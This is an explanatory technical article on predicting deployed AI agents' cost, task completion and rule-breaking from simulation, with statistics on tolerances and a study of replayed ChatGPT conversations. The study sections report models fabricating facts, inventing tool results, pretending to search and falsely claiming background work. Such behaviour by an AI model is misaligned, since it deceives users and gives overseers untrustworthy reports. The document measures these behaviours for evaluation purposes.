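# Predicting how AI agent systems will behave in production from simulation: cost, task completion and norm violations

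## Agent systems, production and the kinds of simulation

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools, such as a database, a browser or a code shell. An agent system is one or more agents with their tools and instructions. A swarm is an agent system in which many agents work at once and can affect one another. Companies use agent systems to answer customers, write software and search documents. Before releasing a new version, called the candidate, developers can run it in simulation, under artificial conditions where its actions reach no real customers or accounts. They hope to learn how it will behave in production, which is real use with real users, data and consequences. In particular, they want to know what a run will cost, how often the agent will finish its task and how often it will break a rule.

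An agent's behaviour is hard to predict because what it does at each step depends on what the customer has written and what the tools have returned so far. The same request can also lead to different actions on two attempts, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A simulation has to supply the customer and the tools, and its value as a forecast depends largely on how it does so.

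### One run from request to outcome

Suppose an online kitchen goods shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent's instructions contain three rules: confirm the customer's identity before opening an order, refund only within 30 days of delivery, and pass any refund above $100 to staff. The agent has three tools, which check identities, read orders and issue refunds.

A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back, and she gives her order number and postcode. The model receives its instructions, a description of the tools and her message. It first makes a tool call, a structured request to the shop's software, to check the postcode against the account. The software returns a match. The model then calls the order tool, which returns a price of $64 and a delivery date six days ago. It calls the refund tool for $64, receives a confirmation number, and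 writes to tell the customer that the money is on its way. The run took three tool calls and four calls to the model.

The trace is the stored record of the run: messages, tool calls, tool results, tokens and outcome. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The model receives the whole run so far at every call, so the input keeps growing. Four calls might use 3,000, 3,200, 3,600 and 3,800 input tokens, a total of 13,600, and produce perhaps 500 output tokens. At an assumed $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the run would cost about 4.8 cents.

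The agent's reply is poor evidence that it completed the task, since it can report a refund that failed. The shop's payment records show whether the refund went through. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked the flight, although the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also gives a refund example much like the kettle case. Automatic checks look for a resolved ticket, a processed refund, and tool calls that verify identity and keep the refund at or below $100. The test also counts turns, tool calls and tokens.

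The trace shows norm violations in the sequence and content of the agent's steps. If the agent looked up the order before checking identity, it broke a rule, even if its reply was polite. Rules about wording, such as a ban on promising compensation, are harder to check with a program. They need a human reader or a model judge, which is a second language model that grades the text against written criteria.

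### Cost, completion and norm violations

The cost of a run is what the operator pays for its model calls and tool calls, including retries. If model call i reads xᵢ tokens and writes yᵢ, at prices a and b per token, and the tools charge F in total, the cost is Σ(a·xᵢ + b·yᵢ) + F. This definition leaves out human work. If the agent refunds the wrong item in a run that costs $0.02, and an employee paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes correcting the mistake, the case costs $5.02. A forecaster can predict either the cost per run or the cost per case but has to say which. The agent's trace doesn't include the repair, and a simulation normally has no staff to make repairs, so a developer who wants the cost per case must get repair times from other records.

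A run completes its task if the final state meets success criteria that the developer wrote beforehand, and the completion rate is the share of runs that do. Poorly written criteria can count a correct refusal as a failure. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 45 days after delivery and the agent rightly declines. If the criterion for every refund request is "refund issued", the run fails, and an agent that follows the refund policy scores worse than one that ignores it. The developer can fix this by writing a separate end state for that task, in which no refund is issued and the agent gives a correct explanation. Anthropic describes a different problem in a flight-booking test, where its model Opus 4.5 failed the written criteria even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the simulated customer a better result than the expected solution. In a survey of 27 AI product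 companies reported in *AlphaEval* (2026), 25.9% had no explicit success criteria.

A simulated success rate for single attempts also should not be taken as a forecast of how consistently an agent will succeed. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

A norm violation is an action or output that breaks a stated rule, such as a company policy, a permission limit or a safety rule, whether or not it causes harm. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) lists typical failures of agents in production, including exposing sensitive information, violating a business policy and acting outside an approved scope. If the refund agent opens an order before checking identity, the run counts as a violation even if the customer is the rightful owner. The same step would have leaked private data to an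 impostor, so a count of harms alone would depend on which customers happened to write in. An unwise action that no rule forbids does not count as a violation, though it may well lower the completion rate.

### Five kinds of simulation

Replay starts from a recorded conversation. The developer cuts it off before one of the old model's replies and lets the candidate model write what comes next, as in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Everything before the cut stays as recorded, including the customer's wording and spelling mistakes, and everything after it is simulated. For a single reply, that is only the candidate's text. But once the candidate calls a tool or asks a question, the record may not contain a matching answer, because the old model may have called a different tool or asked something else.

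Simulated users make longer conversations possible by having a language model play the customer from a script. In Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior*, the documentation of a commercial testing service, the script consists of a starting message and a conversation plan, hidden from the agent, that gives the customer's goals and reactions to likely questions. The conversation stops after a set number of turns, five by default. The agent being tested, its instructions and the scenario stay fixed, while the simulator decides what the customer says and how patient they are. Because the method uses no production data, a developer can test an agent that has never had a user, but the invented customers may not resemble real ones or ask for the same things in the same proportions. Real customers can also stop using a service. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every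 benchmark and still be abandoned by its intended users.

A tool simulator, which may be a program or another language model, answers the agent's tool calls in place of the real system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank kept the live descriptions of its tools but returned synthetic answers from those that hold changeable data. The names and formats of the tools stay fixed, and the simulator makes up the contents. The simulator also has to keep track of what the agent has changed. If the agent refunds an order and then reads it again, the order should show the refund, but a simulator that answers each call afresh may not show it.

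A full artificial environment avoids that problem by running actual software. The agent works in a copy of the shop with its own database, and a second refund for the same kettle fails because the shop's code rejects it. Anthropic cites the research examples WebArena, where an agent operates websites in a browser, and OSWorld, where it controls a whole operating system. In both, the checks inspect what the agent changed, such as files or database entries. Companies often build a staging environment, which is a private copy of their production system, and the checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) includes a complete test run in one before release. The program code and its rules are fixed, but the accounts, stock and requests are made up. Activity by others is usually missing, such as a colleague editing the same order at the same moment.

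A numerical model of workload simulates runs without running an agent. The developer uses past traces to estimate how many requests arrive per hour, how many model calls a run takes, how long each call is and how often calls fail, then keeps those distributions fixed and draws thousands of imaginary runs from them. Suppose that 95% of the shop's runs cost 4.8 cents, while 5% get stuck in retries and cost 60 cents. At 10,000 requests a day, the bill is about $756, but an estimate based only on the typical run would be $480. Such a model is cheap to run and suits questions of cost and load. It cannot reveal a new kind of rule-breaking, because it contains no conversations, and its results apply to a candidate agent only to the extent that the candidate behaves like the agents that produced the traces.

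Developers combine these methods. A test of the refund agent might start with a recorded complaint, continue with a simulated customer and send every tool call to a simulator. Each substitution can create a fidelity gap, a difference between simulation and production that changes the measured outcome. For example, if the simulated customer always gives the correct postcode, the test misses every violation that starts with a wrong postcode, although the cost per call stays the same.

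### Benchmarks, shadow runs, limited releases and A/B tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, which developers use to compare agents. It may use simulated users or an artificial environment. Anthropic notes that the τ-bench series does this, with a model playing customers of shops and airlines. A benchmark differs from a forecast in its choice of tasks. An agent that solves 70% of a benchmark's retail tasks will not necessarily satisfy 70% of one shop's customers, because the tasks are not a sample of that shop's requests.

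In a shadow run, the candidate receives the same live requests as the current agent, but customers see only the current agent's replies. Their follow-up messages therefore respond to the current agent, not the candidate. The operator also has to block the candidate's tool actions, such as refunds, or fake their results, so a shadow run of an agent with tools involves some simulation.

A limited release puts the candidate in front of a small group of real users, often employees or volunteers. An A/B test assigns users at random to the old version or the candidate and compares the results, which avoids the problem that volunteers may differ from other users. Both are production on a small scale, so a wrongly issued refund costs real money. Developers can also check an earlier forecast against the actual rates from either one.

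### How developers build and check deployed agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed survey of practice in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in full production and six in a pilot phase. They also ran an online questionnaire from late July to late October. It received 306 valid responses, and they kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the individual percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

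Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their system can take before it needs user input, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said four or fewer. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's insurance agent always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. This should make simulation easier, because a short run with a fixed order has fewer points where an invented answer can divert it.

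Pan and colleagues state in their paper's summary that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. The figure comes from a survey question on which 31 respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. Some form of human checking was ticked by 74%, model judges by 52% and rule-based checks by 42%. These answers show that human checking is the most common method, but not how heavily each team relies on it. The interviews are better evidence that teams depend primarily on people. All the teams with model judges also had people review the output, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring in production. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events linked to Berkeley, and they advise against reading their percentages as fixed estimates for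 the whole industry. Their questionnaire did not cover whether tests before release had matched behaviour afterwards.

A slightly later and larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, drew 1,340 responses in late November and early December 2025. LangChain sells software for monitoring and testing agents, and 63% of respondents worked in technology, so the sample probably leans towards teams that already monitor and test. Of the respondents, 57.3% had agents in production, most commonly for customer service. Human review stood at 59.8% and model judges at 53.3%, a much smaller gap than in the Berkeley survey. About 89% had some means of observing their agents, but only 52.4% ran tests on prepared cases outside live use. Many organisations seem to have records from which they could build a replay or a workload model, but to do little systematic testing.

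Usage data do not depend on what developers say about themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's programming interface. Claude itself labelled the calls, classifying 73% as appearing to have some human involvement and 0.8% as appearing irreversible. These figures cover only one provider's traffic. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a user's message and its next stop. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The ten-step limit of the 2025 survey may therefore be a poor guide to the most ambitious uses since then.

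The newest evidence concerns software-engineering agents only. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 practitioners between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80 more. Eighteen of the 20 said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. One could run the same model and surrounding software twice, get different scores, and not know whether chance or a design fault caused the difference. Similarly, in the *AlphaEval* survey, 63% of companies had low confidence that a model update improved their product. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees also reported that when a provider updates the underlying model, an agent's planning and tool use can change even though its developers have altered nothing. Simulation results from before the update may then no longer describe the agent in production.

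## What it means to predict within a tolerance

A forecast is within a tolerance if it differs from the production result by no more than a limit the developer set before seeing that result. Such a claim is usually written as "Completion will be 80%, give or take 3 percentage points." This form omits which requests and what period the forecast covers, and it doesn't show whether the developer could have predicted the result as accurately without a simulation.

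### The parts of a tolerance claim

A complete claim specifies the quantity, the error measure, the allowed gap, the traffic and period, the share of forecasts that must fall within the gap, and a baseline to beat. For the kitchen shop's refund agent, the forecast might be that in each of the 12 weeks after release, the agent will complete 80% of the refund requests that customers send through the website, according to the payment records at midnight on the day of the request. The claim would then be that this forecast will be off by no more than 3 percentage points in at least 11 of those weeks, and that its average error will be smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the old agent's completion rate.

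The definition of a predicted quantity includes when it is measured. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that control smart homes, cites a result from the SimuHome simulator in which one agent's success rate at switching lights rose from 44% to 62% with a three-second wait before the lights were checked. Similarly, a refund can be pending at noon and complete by midnight.

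The traffic and period matter because customers ask for different things in January and June, and a forecast for website requests does not extend to telephone requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested its forecasts of rule-breaking by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 using only output from between 7 and 21 days after the model's release.

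A developer who makes several forecasts also has to state how many must fall within their limits. If the shop forecasts 20 kinds of violation, and each forecast has an independent 95% chance of falling within its limit, the chance that all 20 do is 36%. A limit on the average error is easier to meet, because many close forecasts can offset one very bad one.

Traffic engineers write tolerances of this kind for simulated roads. *13.5 Calibration*, from the Texas Department of Transportation's traffic simulation guidance, uses a measure called the GEH statistic. For a simulated flow m and a counted flow c, it is √(2(m − c)²/(m + c)). One set of criteria requires a value below 5 on at least 85% of local road segments. The statistic allows a larger percentage error on quiet roads. For example, 100 simulated vehicles against 60 counted give 4.5, and 1,000 against 850 give 4.9. The same criteria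 require the total flow over all segments to be within 5%, which catches a simulation whose flows are slightly too high everywhere.

A tolerance can be based on the decision that depends on it or on how much the quantity naturally varies. Noblis' *TAT Volume III* (2019), the American federal guidance on which Texas draws, takes the second approach and sets out to replace subjective criteria with statistical ones derived from observed data. If the shop's completion rate moves by 4 points from week to week while the agent stays the same, a tolerance of 1 point for any single week is unrealistic, however good the simulation is.

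The baseline shows whether the simulation contributed anything. Meteorologists use the word skill for a forecast's accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast, such as "no change", and JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to their methods, separates skill from accuracy. One common form is 1 − E/E₀, where E is the forecast's average error and E₀ is the baseline's. A simulation that misses by 2 points when "no change" misses by 4 has a skill of 0.5, and a negative value means that the baseline was more accurate. The guide's example of an accurate forecast with little value is clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Some agent behaviour is also easy to predict. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, nine changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of "no change" was accurate to within 1.5× on all nine.

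### Why correlation is a weaker claim

A developer may instead report that simulated and real rates correlate closely. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line, but that can be any straight line. A tolerance requires each forecast to be close to the actual outcome.

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 20, 40, 60 and 80 of every 100,000 runs on four kinds of request, and the simulation predicted 10, 20, 30 and 40. The correlation between the predicted and true rates is 1.0, but every prediction is half the true rate. A manager who used these predictions to decide how many people to hire to investigate violations would hire half as many as the shop needs.

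Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, showed the same problem with two devices that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The two devices' readings from 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, but one device could read about 80 litres a minute below the other or 76 above it, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use. They recommended reporting the mean difference d (the bias) and the limits of agreement d ± 2s, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should fall between these limits. A reader can compare the limits directly with a tolerance.

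Correlation also depends on how widely the true values vary. In the breathing data it was 0.94 overall, but 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among the rest, although the devices were the same. Rates of misbehaviour vary far more than people's breathing. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 across 60 forecasts for three models, measured on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The real rates ran from below 1 to above 300 per 100,000 responses, so any method that could tell common misbehaviour from rare would correlate fairly well. Even with that high correlation, one of the 60 forecasts was too low by a factor of 21.

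### Direction, ranking and level

A forecast of direction predicts only whether a rate will rise or fall after release. A ranking orders several versions or several kinds of violation. A forecast of level predicts the rate itself, and a tolerance normally applies to this last kind of forecast. Williams and colleagues score direction and level separately and describe accuracy of level as the most ambitious measure of success.

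A simulation can rank versions correctly and still miss the tolerance on every forecast. Suppose three candidate refund agents complete 70%, 74% and 81% of simulated requests, and later complete 78%, 80% and 85% of real ones. The developer would have chosen the best agent from the simulated results, but the forecasts were 4 to 8 points too low, so all three would miss a tolerance of 3 points. Comparing simulated results cancels out a bias that affects all versions equally, but not one that favours a particular version. For instance, if simulated customers answer every question patiently, an agent that asks many questions will do better in simulation than with real customers, who may leave.

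Predicting the exact level of each rate would also give the correct direction of change and ranking, but approximately correct predictions may still get these wrong. Real responses with disallowed sexual content rose from 88.7 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2 to 110.2 under GPT-5.4, while the simulated rate fell from 100.3 to 92.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was within 1.2× of the true level but had the wrong direction, because the real change was no larger than the usual error. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the real harassment rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000 and the simulated rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6, so the forecast had the right direction but was too low by a factor of 1.8.

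### Error measures for cost, completion and violations

Relative error is a suitable measure for cost forecasts. It is |f − a|/a, where f is the forecast and a is the actual value. An error of one cent is 20% of the cost of a five-cent run but less than 2% of the cost of a 60-cent run. The bill is the mean cost multiplied by the number of runs, so a 20% error in the mean is a 20% error in the bill at any volume. Relative limits can become too strict for very small values. The older federal criteria for traffic models therefore allowed travel times to differ by 15% or one minute, whichever was greater, and a developer could set a similar minimum tolerance for very cheap runs.

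Error in task completion is better measured in percentage points, because each point represents the same number of requests. At 10,000 requests a day, 3 points is 300 requests. Relative error depends on whether it is calculated from the completion rate or the failure rate. If the forecast completion rate is 82% and the actual rate is 80%, the error is 2.5% of the completion rate but 10% of the failure rate, which was forecast at 18% and was actually 20%.

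Percentage points are almost useless for measuring error on rare violations, since the difference between 20 and 200 violations per 100,000 runs is only 0.18 points. Relative error understates how wrong low forecasts are, because it can't exceed 100% for an underestimate. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, a forecast of 1 has a relative error of 95% and a forecast of 40 has one of 100%, although the forecast of 1 is much further off in practice. Multiplicative error, max(f/a, a/f), where f is the forecast and a is the actual rate, is 20× for the forecast of 1 and 2× for the forecast of 40. Bland and Altman recommend logarithms for the same reason when differences grow with the size of the measurement, because limits on a logarithmic scale convert back to ratios.

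Multiplicative error is the same for a forecast that is half the true rate as for one that is double it. A developer who thinks underestimating violations is worse than overestimating them can set uneven limits, such as requiring the actual rate to be between a third of the forecast and 1.5 times the forecast.

The ratio is zero or undefined if either rate is zero, which often happens with rare violations. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the raw rate K/N, for K violations in N runs, with (K + ½)/(N + 1). This is equivalent to adding half a violation and half a clean run to the data. If 10,000 runs contain no violations, the smoothed rate is about 5 per 100,000. With 1,000 runs, it is about 50 per 100,000. Smoothing therefore puts a developer who forecasts a low rate from few runs at a disadvantage, because the estimate then depends more on the number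 of runs than on the agent.

### Scoring rules

Statisticians prefer other measures for testing whether one forecasting method beats another. One is binomial negative log-likelihood (NLL), −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)], where p is the forecast rate and production contained K violations in N runs. It measures how surprising that count would be if the forecast were correct, so lower is better, and on average the true rate scores best. A forecast of exactly zero scores infinity if any violation occurs. Otherwise, NLL penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. If 20 violations occur in 100,000 runs, a forecast of 40 scores 6.1 worse than a forecast of 20, and a forecast of 10 scores 3.9 worse.

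NLL also gives common violations more weight. In 322.3 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 presented information that it had marked as untrue in its reasoning. The forecast was 127.2, an error of 2.5×. It used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, and the forecast was 1.7, an error of 21×. The 2.5× error still adds more to the NLL of a perfect forecast, about 105 per 100,000 responses compared with about 73 for the 21× error. NLL is the better guide if every incident matters equally, and multiplicative error is better for finding the kinds of violation that the simulation fails to reproduce.

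The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts about individual runs. It is the mean of (pᵢ − oᵢ)², where pᵢ is the forecast probability for run i and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the refund agent completes 80% of requests. Three quarters of requests are easy and succeed 95% of the time, while the rest succeed 35% of the time. A forecaster who gives every request an 80% chance scores 0.16. A forecaster who can tell which requests are easy, and gives each type its own success rate, scores 0.09. The Brier score is higher, and so worse, for a forecaster who cannot tell easy runs from hard ones, even if the overall rate is right.

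The Brier score also penalizes confident mistakes, up to a maximum of 1 per forecast. Zhan and colleagues used it to score forecasts of whether a pass in a smart-home simulator would become a failure on real devices. One of their baselines gave every pass a 1% risk of failure, so its penalty was 0.98 whenever a pass did fail on the real devices. For very rare events, the score hardly separates good forecasts from useless ones. If violations occur in 20 of every 100,000 runs, a forecast that they never happen scores 0.0002, and so does a perfect forecast of the rate, to four decimal places.

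### How many runs a tolerance needs

Suppose the shop wants to forecast completion, cost and violations, with each forecast falling outside its tolerance by chance alone no more than 5% of the time. If the runs are independent and the simulation has no bias, the shop needs about the following numbers of runs.

| Quantity | Tolerance | Simulated runs, if the production value is known exactly | Runs on each side, if both are sampled |
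|---|---|---|---|
| Completion near 80% | 3 percentage points | 680 | 1,370 |
| Mean cost, with a standard deviation 1.5 times the mean | 20% | 216 | 432 |
| 20 violations per 100,000 runs | a factor of two | 40,000 | 80,000 |

Predicting the completion rate within the tolerance requires 1.96²·p(1 − p)/d² runs, where p is the completion rate (0.8), d is the tolerance (0.03, or 3 points) and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives a 95% interval. Halving the tolerance to 1.5 points would quadruple the number of runs.

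For mean cost, the number of runs needed is (1.96·v/r)², where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean and r is the allowed relative error. A v of 1.5 is plausible for an agent that sometimes gets stuck. In the earlier shop example, where 5% of runs got stuck in retries, the mean was 7.56 cents and the standard deviation was 12 cents, so v was about 1.6. With v = 1.5 and r = 0.2, the formula gives 216 runs. But if 5% of runs get stuck, only about 11 of the 216 would be expensive, and the estimate would depend heavily on those few runs.

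When violations are rare, the precision of an estimated violation rate depends more on the number of violations observed, K, than on the number of runs. The standard error of the log rate is about 1/√K, so estimating the rate to within a factor of two with 95% confidence requires about eight violations (1.96/√K = ln 2). At 20 violations per 100,000 runs, that takes about 40,000 runs. If the production rate is also estimated from a sample, both estimates add uncertainty, and each sample needs about 16 violations, or 80,000 runs. For violations that occur once in millions of runs, estimating the rate by counting becomes impractical.

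These numbers are too low if the runs resemble one another. Suppose the shop writes 68 customer scripts and runs each ten times. If the outcomes of two runs of the same script have a correlation of 0.5, the 680 runs carry as much information as 680/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 124, independent runs, so the margin grows from 3 points to 7. Interaction between the agents in a swarm adds further dependence.

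Adding simulated runs reduces variance but not bias. The Developmental Testbed Center (2018), an American weather-forecasting centre, explains that mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose that patient simulated customers raise the agent's completion rate to 86%, when the real rate is 80%. With 680 simulated runs, the typical error is 6.1 points. With 68,000, it is still 6.0, although the reported margin has narrowed from 2.6 points to about 0.3. A very small simulation might appear accurate by luck, because 68 runs have roughly a one-in-five chance of landing within 3 points of the real rate, against about 1% for 680 runs.

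A bias smaller than the tolerance increases the number of runs needed to meet it. If the simulation is 2 points too high, the 3-point tolerance leaves only 1 point for chance error on that side, and the shop needs about 4,000 runs instead of 680. Bland and Altman note that one can subtract a consistent bias. For an agent, this requires earlier pairs of simulated and production results, and it works only if the bias stays the same for the new candidate.

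### Why developers must freeze forecasts

Suppose the shop tries ten levels of patience for its simulated customers and keeps the one that best reproduces last month's completion rate. The match shows only that the shop can fit a number it already knows. Engineers call this calibration, and TxDOT recommends also comparing the model with data that the modeller did not use to calibrate it.

A developer who has seen the outcome can also choose a flattering error measure. If the forecast was 10 violations per 100,000 and the result was 30, the developer can report an error of 0.02 percentage points, which sounds negligible, instead of a threefold error, which fails a twofold tolerance. The developer could also drop a kind of violation that the forecast got wrong, change the dates or rewrite the model judge's instructions so that it counts fewer cases. Freezing the forecast therefore means fixing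 the error measure, tolerance limits, violation categories, period and grading procedure as well as the predicted numbers.

Zhan and colleagues fixed their predictors and thresholds before they opened the test results, using cryptographic hashes that would reveal any later change. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and revised them after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had inspected the outcomes. A forecast fixed at that stage can still test the method fairly, but it comes too late to inform the release.

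### Valid for a stated purpose

Even a successful frozen forecast supports only a limited conclusion about the simulation. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013), a standard account in simulation engineering, holds that a model is valid only for a stated purpose. A model meant to answer several questions needs a separate check for each, and it may be valid under some conditions but not others. For instance, a simulator whose customers always give the correct postcode might be valid for predicting cost but not violations, and success with refunds would not make it valid for complaints about late deliveries. Sargent also says the developer should specify the required accuracy before building the model or very early in the work.

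Sargent calls the risk of rejecting a valid model the model builder's risk, and the risk of accepting an invalid one the model user's risk. He considers it extremely important to keep the user's risk small. A common check, testing whether simulated and production results differ significantly, limits the builder's risk instead. Suppose that 100 simulated runs give a completion rate of 86% and the production rate is 80%. The 95% interval for the simulated rate runs from about 79% to 93%, which includes 80%. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, and a developer might declare the simulator valid although its estimate is off by twice the tolerance. Fewer runs would widen the interval and make the test easier to pass.

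A stricter test accepts the simulator only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The shop would then need about 2,300 runs, rather than 680, to give an unbiased simulator a 90% chance of passing. Zhan and colleagues argue that even then the result holds only for the exact conditions of the comparison. By that standard, the shop would have to repeat the test whenever the model, the tools or the mix of requests changed.

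## Norm violations: replaying production conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations with each model's successor in the GPT-5 series to forecast how often the successor would break rules in real use, and compared the forecasts with production. Replay usually showed which kinds of violation would become much more or much less common. In the best-controlled test, on GPT-5.4, replay predicted the rates no better overall than assuming they would stay the same.

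### The five steps

Williams and colleagues begin by drawing user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. The prefix is the recorded conversation up to and including the chosen message, and it may contain several earlier replies by the old model. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so common requests make up about the same share of the sample as they do of real use.

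Next, the candidate writes a single reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates production and includes tools such as a web browser. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the researchers' estimates.

An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. For each kind on the list, they freeze a grader, which is a set of instructions for a model judge. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

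OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, instead uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.2 failed 19% of its harassment prompts, but only 0.056% of the model's replies in production contained harassment. To turn such scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line, log q = α log x + β, where x is the failure rate on the difficult prompts and q is the production rate. They fitted a separate line for each kind of violation, with only GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as data points. All three models had scored zero failures on extremism, so there was almost nothing to fit that line to. Replay needs no conversion because its result is already a rate per ordinary message.

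### Data and graders

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. The study excluded enterprise accounts, API traffic, the Codex coding agent, temporary chats, OpenAI employees and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts describe ordinary consumer chat.

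Eleven of the 20 categories concern content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, hate and the encouragement of unhealthy emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or telling the user that work is continuing in the background when it is not. One of the nine counts remarks in the model's reasoning that it is being tested, which breaks no rule. GPT-5 Thinking graded all 20 categories. For the honesty categories, it also read the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

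Using the same grader before and after release keeps the two measurements comparable but does not remove the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all harassment in both samples, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. The study therefore tests whether replay predicts what the grader will count. OpenAI had validated these graders for its earlier releases. However, OpenAI employees ran the study with the company's own models, grader and data, and outsiders cannot recheck the labels because the conversations are private.

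### How the GPT-5.4 forecast changed

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered predictions before seeing any outcomes only for GPT-5.4. They also registered three hypotheses: that replay would predict more accurately than the previous model's real rates, that it would predict more accurately than the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear above a set frequency.

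The team filed its forecast on 6 March 2026. On 20 April, it replaced that forecast with one from a more realistic version of the simulation, keeping the same categories, measurement period and scoring rule. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

Once they had looked, they found two mistakes. A programming error had made the estimates from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. The registration also gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, when it was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322.3, so the wrong number made "no change" look like a much poorer forecast than it was. Both mistakes had favoured replay, and the researchers report only corrected results in the body of their paper. An appendix gives the outcome of the two comparisons at each stage:

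| Forecast | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. For each category, Williams and colleagues subtracted the baseline's NLL from replay's. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible combinations of plus and minus signs that would favour replay at least as much as the real result does. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and in the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts, 24 of them did, giving a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not count this as confirmation of their hypothesis, since they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The forecast of 6 March, the only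 one from around the time of release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

OpenAI had also published forecasts for 11 categories of forbidden content in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. Converted to rates per 100,000 replies, these forecasts were within a factor of two of the later production rates in seven categories, compared with nine for the revised forecast. For sexual content, the card's forecast was 47, the revised forecast was 92 and the production rate was 110. OpenAI had expected production rates to be lower than the card's figures because other safeguards also act on the model's output, but ten of the 11 were higher. The comparison is only rough. For GPT-5.2's sexual content, the card gives a rate of about 60 per 100,000 and the paper gives 89, so the sample or the grading had probably changed between the two documents.

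The system card describes these forecasts as a pilot based on earlier research, which Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. OpenAI says the earlier research could predict whether real rates would rise very significantly. Predicting this is much easier than predicting the rates themselves.

### Predicting the direction of change

Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories. Over the three changes of model, 13 rates in those categories rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues found that replay predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts for seven. Replay was wrong only on sexual content under GPT-5.2, where the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 while the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8. Only four of the 13 changes occurred with GPT-5.4, where the forecast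 was blind, and replay got all four right. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

Replay's lead is partly due to the extremism category. Every model scored zero failures on the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change at all three releases, which counted as three misses. On the other ten large changes, Challenging Prompts was right seven times and replay nine times. On the 14 smaller changes, replay predicted the direction correctly eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, both close to chance.

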